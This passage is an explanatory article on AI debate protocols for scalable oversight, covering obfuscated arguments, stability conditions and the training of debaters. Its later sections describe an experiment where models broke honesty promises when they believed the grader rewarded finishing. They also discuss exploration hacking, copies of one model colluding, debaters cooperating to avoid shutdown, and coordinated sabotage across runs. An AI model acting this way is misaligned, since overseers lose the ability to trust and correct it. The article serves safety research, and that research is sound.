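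Without such knowledge, the judge has to choose whether to risk accepting a false answer or missing a true one. Rejecting every argument that its author can't fully defend is safer if accepting a false answer is worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this choice in their protocol, which rejects arguments whose conclusions are too sensitive to the probabilities of their steps, including some correct ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* allows arguments that are more sensitive, but checking them takes more computation. The safer choice makes debate much less useful if Barnes and Christiano are right that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debaters to verify.

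## Which debate protocols restore the guarantee, and at what cost?

The minimax argument fails when a debater can use obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater has no way to win with the computation available to it. Since 2023, computer scientists have designed debate rules that give it one. These rules require the debater who proposes an answer either to write out its whole argument or to use an argument that still holds if it contains some mistakes.

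### What the rules have to promise

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the promise precisely. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes and Bob argues that it is no.

- *Completeness.* If the answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with at least some probability c, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness.* If the answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning to at most s, whatever she does.

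Here c is more than a half and s is less than a half. The honest debater must do this with feasible computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Together, these properties restore the step of the minimax argument that obfuscation removed. By being honest, Alice can win with probability at least c if the answer is yes, and Bob can win with probability at least 1 − s if it is no. In any equilibrium, the side with the right answer therefore wins more than half the time. If that side wins 60% of debates, the majority verdict across 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

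At least for the questions that the proof covers, a protocol with these two properties makes lying harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues had hoped.

The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any small question, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, in one step. The debaters can use the oracle too, but they do so by predicting what a person would say, which takes computing power and no human time. Only the judge's questions go to real people. The proofs count whatever people answer as correct, so they don't protect against mistakes that people make consistently.

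Treating judgment as a black box also rules out some well-known methods for checking a long calculation by questioning a single untrusted machine. The main theorems behind those methods become false when the calculation includes calls to a black box. Having two debaters compete avoids this problem.

### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step that leads to her answer. If a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
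2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the earlier ones. Bob can find it by doing the work himself and comparing the steps, which takes about as long as it took Alice. She can't hide the flaw among steps that nobody can assess, because every step must be small enough for a person to judge.

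Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and pool the results. Alice follows them and gives her reasons for including or excluding each study. If Bob thinks she was wrong to exclude one, people need to look only at that study.

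People may disagree about whether the study is flawed, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Alice might predict that 75% of people would call the study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't dispute it, the debaters draw an answer at random, with a 75% chance of "flawed". Each contributes a random number to the draw, so neither can rig it.

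Small errors in these predictions can add up. If Alice overstated each of 1,000 probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, she might change the outcome without any single error being large enough to notice. The proof therefore requires that if every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of people the judge must poll grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

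The number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be impractically large. When K is 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million human answers on the disputed step. A tighter proof could probably reduce this.

Doubly-efficient debate covers any question whose answer people could check with enough patience, including those where Alice has to devise the plan herself. But she has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism a reviewer might make. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that when an AI system has learned useful shortcuts from its training data, the full argument might be as long as the data.

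### How little the judge has to read

Judges in other kinds of debate may have to read and weigh a long exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) shows how to avoid this by applying the same three moves to the judge's reasoning, which Alice writes out after the debate. If the original judge's reasoning would have been of manageable length, the number of bits the new judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

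The judge can't read much less than that. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, could reach fewer than a million different bits, counting every path their choices might take. So if the answer could depend on any of a million bits in the question, the judge needs to read at least 20. Letting the judge choose at random, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers that minimum by at most about three bits.

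A judge's reading time therefore need not limit debate, at least in theory. But these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so little reading is enough when debaters' computing power is limited.

### Setting a trap for a bluffing debater

Debaters have to break claims into sub-claims and expand only some of them to avoid writing out everything, which allows obfuscation again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims to know.

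Suppose Alice says she has checked that no range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the product. If the copy says none do, Bob reveals his primes and wins. If it says it doesn't know, this suggests Alice was bluffing about RSA-2048.

Bob's problem has to look exactly like the real one, or Alice could recognise the trap. He also needs to know its answer, and for some problems he can't feasibly create one whose answer he knows. Even when he can, an "I don't know" counts against Alice only if the two problems are equally hard. Irving said in the discussion of the proposal that nobody knew how to express that assumption in a useful form.

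### Estimating instead of refuting

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of it is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or accepts it. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
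3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. These imply a new probability for the original claim, which settles Alice's bet.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim, which settles the final bet.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is probably right. Bob loses whatever Alice wins.

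In the earlier example of a false argument with 100 steps, one step is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because he also says that exactly one step is false. If Alice bets that 99% is too low for some step, she gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. She has a 99% chance of picking a true step, so she gains nothing on average. Bob's uncertainty no longer puts him at a disadvantage, because Alice can expect to gain only if she knows more than he does.

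An honest Alice also needs protection from a dishonest Bob. Suppose her claim is true, but Bob's probability for it is 40 percentage points too low. To stay consistent, he has to underestimate some of the sub-claims. If her argument is robust enough, he has to be wrong by at least 10 points about one of them. Alice picks that one, and the stakes in the next round are four times as high, so an error of 10 points is penalized as much as one of 40 points was before. If he reduces his error to 2.5 points in the following round, the stakes rise fourfold again. Eventually a person gives the answer, and Bob is penalized for his error.

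This works only if Bob cannot make his errors shrink faster than the stakes grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the required property ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's truth value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In the example, ρ is 4.

If a true argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, ρ is 100. Bob can call the conclusion false while being wrong by only one point about each step. His estimates then match those an honest Bob would give for the obfuscated argument, so the protocol gives the same result for both arguments, and Alice does badly with either. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the protocol therefore needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because a dishonest Alice does badly with or without it.

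The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors on the version published in July 2026.

Alice has to be able to answer every sub-claim she uses, and Bob has to do more computing than she does. The proof constructs a suitable Bob by starting with one who considers every combination of answers equally likely, then correcting his estimates whenever Alice could gain from them on average. A limited number of corrections is enough, and each one adds a limited amount of computation.

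However, the limits still allow a lot of work. If q is the number of sub-claims in each round, Bob's work grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, among other factors. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten. His work also grows by a factor of about ρ² with each extra round, so the proof guarantees a saving over checking every sub-claim only if q is larger than ρ². With ρ equal to 4, that means at least 17 sub-claims, and 2³ᑫ is then over two quadrillion. These figures are upper bounds, and a trained Bob might need much less work.

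No one could use the construction to build Bob, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but he still has to be found through training. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, says this is probably unavoidable.

Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the protocol, Irving says that an Alice who is much stronger than Bob, or very different from him, could use arguments he can't defend against. This condition is weaker than the economists' requirement that advocates be informed, because Bob needs to know where the flaw is only if Alice does.

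### Checking a few papers at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in 2026 by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, covers the same class of problems with a simpler game:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers to the sub-claims have to imply her answer to the question.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses.
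3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat the process for it.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption, which the judge will accept if most of the 300 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. She says that 200 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 150 do, so at least 50 of her 200 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he checks one of the 200 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim, and after ten independent picks his chance is at least 94%. The chances would be the same if she claimed 200,000 of 300,000 papers.

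Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 50 support the assumption. A single mistake would overturn her majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. The table shows how his task gets easier as her claimed majority grows.

| Papers out of 99 that Alice says support her | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Bob's chance of finding one with one random check | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
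| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, making the total of all the weights as small as possible while keeping the sum in every sensitive block at 1 or more. That smallest total is ρ.

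With 300 papers, Bob gives a weight tᵢ of 1/50 to each of the 200 that Alice says support her, so any 50 of them have a total weight of 1 and all 200 have a total weight ρ of 4. He then picks one sub-claim, choosing each with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. Their total weight is at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, or one in four.

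The weights can differ. Suppose a drug deserves approval if it is safe and most of 300 studies found a benefit, and Alice says that it is safe and that 200 studies found one. Her conclusion fails if she is wrong about safety or about at least 50 of the 200 studies, so Bob gives safety a weight of 1 and each study a weight of 1/50. The weights add up to 5, so he checks safety one time in five and a random one of the 200 studies otherwise. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a one in five chance of checking a false sub-claim.

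Requiring an argument's fractional block sensitivity to be at most ρ is equivalent to requiring ρ-stability, so the two protocols accept the same arguments.

### The price of each extra level

A sub-claim often needs an argument of its own. For example, whether a paper is correct may depend on its data, methods and calculations. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error at each of d levels, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. About ρᵈ debates therefore give a good chance of exposing a false answer, whereas checking everything would mean judging qᵈ claims.

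Suppose each claim has 99 sub-claims, ρ is 4, and there are three levels, which gives 970,299 claims at the bottom. A single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1 in 64, and at least one of 192 debates does so with probability at least 95%. One loss is enough to reject Alice's answer, because an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate.

The debaters could also combine this kind of argument with doubly-efficient debate. The judge would then need only one human answer, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims.

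*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level. Even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, and both can see the whole tree of sub-claims, they need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human answers between them to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, however people would answer. In the example, 95% reliability requires at least 58 answers.

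The proof reverses the human answers in a sensitive block that Bob and the judge are unlikely to ask about. This changes the correct conclusion, but Alice can still make exactly the same argument. Unless Bob or the judge asks about that block, they see the same thing in both cases, so the judge reaches the same verdict and must be wrong in one of them. A judge who could check nothing had the same problem, because what the debaters said did not depend on the truth.

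The bound counts the human answers that Bob predicts as well as those that the judge collects. Doubly-efficient debate needs to ask a real person only one question because Bob predicts the other answers.

Going beyond this limit would require knowing something about how human answers relate to each other, instead of treating each as separate. The classical method for checking one machine's work inspects its calculation. The equivalent here would be reading the code for human judgment. The paper considers this implausible but leaves open whether a weaker assumption might help.

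Bob's role in this protocol is also very different from that of a rival in the economic models, who has evidence of his own. Bob only needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims, not anything about caffeine or statistics. He is more like an auditor who picks receipts at random, and a simple program could do much of his work.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge without a rival, even when the calculation relies on human judgments. The protocols work if the calculation can tolerate errors in a small fraction of those judgments, or if the judgments follow a suitable algebraic pattern. When an argument is robust to such errors, a judge may therefore be able to replace competition with random checks.

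### Which kind of equilibrium is easier to train for?

In doubly-efficient debate and in the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, Alice, commits to a strategy first and the other, Bob, responds to it. For every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a response that makes it unprofitable on average, but different dishonest strategies may require different responses.

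This matters because the debaters learn together. If Bob has learned good estimates for Alice's current arguments and she finds a new way to obfuscate, his estimates may be poor for her new arguments. If they are, training reinforces her lying until he catches up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In the 2026 protocol, an honest Bob follows the same procedure whatever Alice does, so he has nothing to relearn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice, although it reports no experiments. Whether training reaches either kind of equilibrium is a separate question.

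The guarantees also differ in whether they apply to each individual question. At equilibrium in prover-estimator debate, Alice is right about all but a small share of the questions, and those exceptions could be the most important ones. The other two protocols reward honesty on each question separately.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | The 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
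| Arguments it accepts | Any that people could check in full, with T steps | Those with sensitivity of at most ρ at each of d levels | The same |
| Debaters' work | About T log T | Bob's grows with 2³ᑫ and about ρ²ᵈ | About ρᵈ short debates |
| Questions to people | One, or about K² if people disagree | One per debate | One per debate |
| Equilibrium | Honesty is dominant | Stackelberg, with Alice first | Honesty is dominant |
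| Guarantee | Every question | Average over questions | Every question |

The incentive to play even a dominant strategy may be weak. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, a lying Alice could win up to 63 of 64 debates, while an honest Alice with a robust argument wins all 64, so training would have to detect a small difference. If the true answer has only sensitive arguments, the incentive is reversed, because an honest Alice loses every debate on Bob's objection while a liar who invents a comfortable majority usually wins. Rewarding Alice only if she wins every one of many debates largely removes the advantage of lying. Over 192 debates, the liar has less than a 5% chance of winning them all, but an honest Alice with only sensitive arguments still has no chance.

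### How much of the original problem is left?

Barnes, who with Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate. But in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, she said the work should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem when arguments are broken into sub-claims. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting good ones.

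She also said the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started from. In the RSA-2048 example, a dishonest Alice who claims that no range contains a factor now does badly, as she should. But an honest Alice has to prove that the fast test for primes is reliable, and that proof also depends on every step. If she presents it as a list of sub-claims, she does badly too.

Brown-Cohen and Irving largely accept this. They say they have found one way to make arguments stable, but have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving replied to Barnes that he agreed with her assessment. Pfau, who worked with Buhl on the safety case for debate, was less convinced. He thought many people would learn something significant from the result that obfuscation threatens only completeness.

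In the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue that the restriction is reasonable. If every step depends on imprecise human judgment, people should be suspicious of a conclusion that a single mistake could overturn. The researchers hope that most important questions will be either mathematical or scientific. Mathematical claims depend on every step, but a proof assistant can check them. Scientific claims usually rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, so they may have stable arguments. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest Alice could submit her proof to the proof assistant and use debate for anything left over.

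Many real arguments mix the two, and UK AISI expects most to have at least one unstable step. For example, an AI system might first have to interpret a vague question. If it misinterprets the question, all the evidence it then collects could be about the wrong thing. A proof assistant can't check the interpretation, and going with the majority of papers can't correct it.

Evidence can also look more robust than it is. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that an argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports its most basic claims. But if 200 papers all rely on the same faulty dataset, they are not 200 separate reasons to believe the conclusion, even though a person who checks any one of them may find nothing wrong. The judge has to notice that the papers aren't independent when deciding whether a majority of them should settle the question, before Bob picks one to check.

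Barnes thinks debate might still work if obfuscation is rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

The other is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians who understand the test for primes can quickly see whether a proposed step in its proof is right, but nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept the long, delicate proof and still reject the obfuscated argument. The 2026 lower bound suggests that it would need information about the debaters' understanding, or about human judgment, that black-box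 questions don't provide.

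## Does training debaters to win make their interests truly opposed?

A protocol can make honesty the best way to win, but that helps only if the debaters are trying to win. Even if a developer gives them exactly opposed rewards, training may not make their interests exactly opposed.

### When both debaters give the same answer

In the original debate game, both debaters may choose the same answer. The judge then ends up with that answer whoever wins, so neither debater gains by showing that it is wrong.

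In equilibrium, two debaters shouldn't both give a false answer if either knows the true one. When their answers match, each wins about half the time. A debater that switched to the true answer would win more often, provided the judge could follow its argument. If neither debater knows the true answer, neither can deliberately make that switch, so both may give a false one.

For example, suppose each debater's preferred answer is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and the judge always picks the right answer when the debaters disagree. If their mistakes are independent, debate cuts the error rate to 4%, the share of questions both get wrong. If three quarters of one debater's mistakes are also the other's, debate cuts it only to 15%. If they make all the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might, debate doesn't help at all. Training can still reach equilibrium in this situation, because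 neither debater has a better answer to switch to.

Assigning the debaters opposite sides guarantees that one of them defends the right answer, as long as it is one of the two assigned. Supplying those two answers is easy for an exam question and hard for an open research problem. A debater that has to defend an answer it would not have chosen may also find evidence it would otherwise have missed. But while assigning sides makes the debaters' payoffs opposed on every question, it doesn't ensure that they are informed.

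### What do trained debaters pursue?

Reinforcing behavior that earns a high reward does not guarantee that a model will pursue the reward itself. In one case, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's behaviour follows what it believes will be rewarded. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. When the grader, the process that scores a model's output, rewards the right thing, a model that wants what its developers want behaves just like one that wants a high score, so watching the models work would not have distinguished the two. Telling a model in its instructions what the grader rewards is also unreliable, because the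 model may suspect a test and change its behaviour.

The researchers instead trained two copies of each saved model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

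Of two copies of a model from late in training, the one that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other 9%. For a model from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The models also sided with the grader more on coding style as training went on. Their choices between users and developers, which didn't involve a grader, changed much less.

A reward-seeking model may do what scores well instead of what its developers intended, which is bad for most purposes. For debate it is partly good, because the minimax argument assumes debaters whose only goal is a favorable verdict, and reinforcement learning seems to push models in that direction. But the experiment did not involve debates, and the effect may depend on the task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation, not as a fixed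 trait.

A model can also seek reward as a means to some other end, such as preventing developers from changing its goals. While someone is scoring it, it may behave the same way as a model that seeks reward for its own sake, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

Whether another aim undermines debate depends on how much it matters to the debaters compared with winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each debater, and both also gain *m* if the judge accepts a particular false answer. The debater with the true answer gets 1 by winning and *m* by letting its opponent win. As long as *m* is less than 1, it prefers to win, so the two remain opposed over the verdict. But *m* can vary with the question. Two debaters that both want to avoid being shut down might compete hard over thousands of chemistry questions and cooperate on the one about whether their own code is safe, and the average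 result over all the questions would hardly show that cooperation.

Even an honest debater that wins may serve another aim through its choice of what to disclose, as Holland and colleagues argue.

### One model on both sides

AI debate usually sets a model against a copy of itself. In 1,000 debates between two equally good copies, with assigned sides and a judge who always recognises the better case, each copy defends the truth about 500 times and wins those debates. If the copies instead always let the false answer win, each still wins about 500. Zero-sum payoffs add up to the same total however the copies play, so a model that cared about both copies' rewards would have no reason to prefer the truth.

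However, training reinforces whatever each copy did in the debates it won, not whatever raised the total. If the copy with the true answer occasionally breaks the arrangement and wins, training makes that more common and the arrangement collapses. The arrangement can therefore last only if neither copy tries to break it.

Buhl and colleagues call this kind of problem exploration hacking. A model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it.

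Using two different models could make shared mistakes and collusion less likely. But the models may still have learned from much of the same text, and one may be stronger than the other.

### Has training reached equilibrium?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch depends on training reaching an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing how it behaves across all debates. They break this down into three claims:

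- *Suitable debaters exist.* Some pair of models with realistic computing power would be in equilibrium. A mathematical proof about the protocol could establish this.
- *Training has settled.* Further training brings little improvement, and the debaters' answers look reasonable.
- *Training has settled in the right place.* The debaters have no much better strategy that training failed to find.

Even the second claim is harder to check than it sounds. Win rates don't help when a model debates itself, because equally matched copies win half their debates at every stage of training. Beating its previous version isn't enough either. In rock, paper, scissors, a player can beat its previous self forever by cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

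The third claim is harder still. Suppose the only reply that exposes a certain lie takes three unusual steps, and the first two achieve nothing without the third. If a debater tries each step independently in one of every 1,000 debates, it will find the full reply about once in a billion debates. Training may appear to have settled long before then, with the liar still winning. Fast methods can find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but debates in ordinary language are far too large for that. Buhl and colleagues also warn that good play could be slow to learn if a model has to turn its intuitions into very long arguments.

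Exploration hacking would look much the same from the outside, but the debater would be avoiding the reply instead of failing to find it. The argument therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, evidence that the debaters are not passing up high rewards. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, there may have been no better attack to find. But if the other debater is a copy, it may miss the same attacks or have the same reason to hold back. Another proposal is to collect many replies from a model the developer trusts and pick the best. If that reply does better than the trained debater's own, training has missed a better strategy. This test can reveal a missed strategy only if the trusted model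 can find it.

Buhl and colleagues still think exploration guarantees are a more promising goal than proving that a model has no hidden aims, because the reward provides a clear standard to measure against. But that standard depends on the quality of the judge, and if the judge rewards wrong answers, exploring more thoroughly may just help the debaters find more ways to win with them.

An equilibrium reached in training also may not last once people start using the system. A debater that tells the truth only because a rival would expose a lie loses that reason when it answers alone. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing to run debates on the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and retraining it on the results. They hope this will keep its rate of bad actions below a known limit, in a setting where a few bad actions can do little harm.

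Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage would take at least five bad actions. If the mistakes are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But over 100 runs, the agent takes about 100 bad actions, which could do much more harm if the agent coordinated them. Buhl and colleagues would reset the agent's data centre between runs to stop it from passing on messages. They note that the agent might still coordinate across runs without messages, because each run uses the same underlying system and the agent in one run might work out what it would do in the others.

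### How opposed do the interests need to be?

Opposition matters because a single adviser whose goal differs from the user's can leave the user no better off, however well informed it is. Suppose a drug suits 30% of patients, and an AI adviser can identify them, but its goal is to get the drug prescribed as often as possible. Without advice, the doctor never prescribes it and is right 70% of the time. The adviser recommends it for every patient it suits and for three in seven of the others. Half of the recommendations are then correct, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them. The doctor wrongly prescribes the drug to 30% of all patients, so is still right only 70% of the time.

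Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove that the same is true for any number of yes-or-no questions if the answers are independent. If the answers are related, the user may gain from the adviser, but gets at most one and a half times as many right as without it.

A second adviser with exactly opposite aims would help, but *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the aims do not have to be exactly opposite. In its main example, a doctor consults medical AI systems from different drug companies. Each system's objective includes both better treatment for patients and sales of its own company's drug.

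The table gives illustrative numbers for two companies. The doctor values each drug at its percentage chance of working. Each company's system adds 40 points for its own drug.

| Value to | Drug A | Drug B | A generic drug that neither company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Company A's system | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Company B's system | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Average of the two systems | 80 | 70 | 70 |

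We can leave out the generic drug for now. Neither system can be trusted alone, since company B's system prefers the worse drug. Their interests aren't completely opposed, because both would prefer drug A if it were better by more than 40 points. But the average of their values is always 20 points above the doctor's, so it ranks the two drugs correctly.

Collina and colleagues require something like this for every possible action *a* and state of the world *y*. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) the payoff of system *i*. There must be nonnegative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* is always within ε of *u*(*a*, *y*). With drugs A and B, each weight is one half, *c* is −20 and ε is zero.

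The proof resembles the minimax argument:

1. If any one system switched to giving the advice that a perfectly aligned system would give, the user would do at least as well as with the aligned system alone.
2. In equilibrium, no system gains by switching. The weighted average of their payoffs is therefore at least as high as it would be after a switch, provided that the outcome of a switch does not depend on which system makes it.
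3. The weighted average follows the user's payoff to within ε. In equilibrium, the user is therefore at most 2ε worse off than with the aligned system.

In the minimax argument, the advocates' payoffs add up to a constant, but here a suitably weighted sum of them is roughly the user's payoff.

In the generic drug example, the match is imperfect. Setting *c* to −10 makes the average 10 points too high for the two companies' drugs and 10 points too low for the generic, so ε is 10 and the doctor could lose up to 20 points. If the doctor prescribes drug A to half of the patients and drug B to the other half, the doctor gets an average of 55 instead of the 70 from the generic. Each system gets an average of 75, more than the 70 it would get from the generic, so neither has a reason to mention it, just as neither furnace salesman had a reason to mention the heat pump.

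### Would AI debaters meet this condition?

If debaters cared only about winning, no weighted average of their payoffs could match the payoff of a user who wants the truth, because their payoffs would depend on which answer the judge picks, not on which one is true. The minimax argument is still necessary for such debaters.

A slight preference for the truth would be enough, however. Suppose each debater gets 1 for winning and 0.1 more if the judge is right. Their payoffs add up to 1, plus 0.2 when the judge is right. If each debater's payoff is given a weight of 5, the weighted sum equals the user's payoff plus a constant. (The weights may add up to more than 1 in this result.) But large weights also magnify anything else both debaters want. If each gained just 0.01 from some false verdict, the user could lose up to 10 percentage points of accuracy without violating the guarantee.

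Collina and colleagues prove three versions of their guarantee, which make different demands on the user:

| What the user does | What else has to be true | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every system and makes the best possible use of their answers | A single aligned system could show the user the best action | Within 2ε of what an aligned system would provide |
| Honestly reports estimates in each round, then chooses with some randomness, favoring actions that look better | What the user and the systems know overlaps enough, and they talk for long enough | Within 2ε of the best result possible with everyone's information, minus further losses from poor estimates and random choices |
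| Tests every system, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | Within 2ε of what an aligned system would provide |

In all three, the systems have the same information as each other, commit in advance to how they will converse, and reach equilibrium. The user has to draw correct conclusions from what they say.

The second version can need a very long conversation. Under the published formula, the user could need about 600 trillion rounds in the worst case to learn the value of each of two actions to within a tenth of the full scale, 99% of the time. Real conversations might need far fewer. The third version avoids the problem because the systems compete for the user. A system that the user would otherwise reject can win the user over by offering better advice.

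The systems also have to take each other into account. In another of the paper's examples, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's payoff is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer makes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones look innocent. Half of the defendants who look innocent are then guilty, and the judge, who acquits in a tie, lets them all go. As a result, a third of all defendants are guilty but go free, whereas in equilibrium the judge would make no mistakes. Two AI systems trained separately, each alone with the judge, might behave like these lawyers when they first debated each other.

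A suitable mix of systems might arise by accident if developers all aim for the user's values and miss in random, independent ways. With ten possible actions, ten states and payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, about 1,700 systems are enough, by the paper's formula, for a 95% chance that the simple average of their payoffs is within 0.05 of the user's for every combination of action and state. But a mistake shared by all the systems stays in the average however many there are.

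Collina and colleagues looked for such a mix by giving a language model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films and comparing the results with real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted mix had a mean squared error more than 70% lower than the best single version's. But the simple average did worse than the best single version, which suggests that the versions shared some of their errors. The researchers also used viewers' ratings to choose the weights. The guarantee requires only that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them, but checking that they exist takes some examples with known answers.

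Serving many users at once can create a further problem. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that a similar condition protects every user if each company can offer different users different models. But if each company must offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything useful. A company may withhold information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it.

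### Rewards that depend on the other agent

Drug companies bring their own preferences, but a developer can set an AI agent's rewards, and so may be able to offset a bias it can't remove. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents who both know the right action but are each biased away from it by an amount the developer doesn't know. They propose coupling the agents' rewards, so that what one agent gains from an action depends on what the other does.

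For example, two agents each choose a dose of a drug. The right dose is 50 mg, but the first agent prefers 60 mg and the second prefers 45 mg. Each loses the square of the distance between its chosen dose and its preferred one. The developer doesn't know the right dose or how far each agent's preferred dose is from it, only that the second agent's bias is always half the size of the first's and in the opposite direction.

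Penalizing both agents equally for disagreeing would not solve the problem. With a heavy enough penalty, they would both choose about 52.5 mg, halfway between the doses they prefer. The penalty has to be larger for the agent with the larger bias. If *D* is the difference between the two doses, the method of Bergemann and colleagues gives these rewards:

- First agent: −(2/(3η) − 1/2)*D*²
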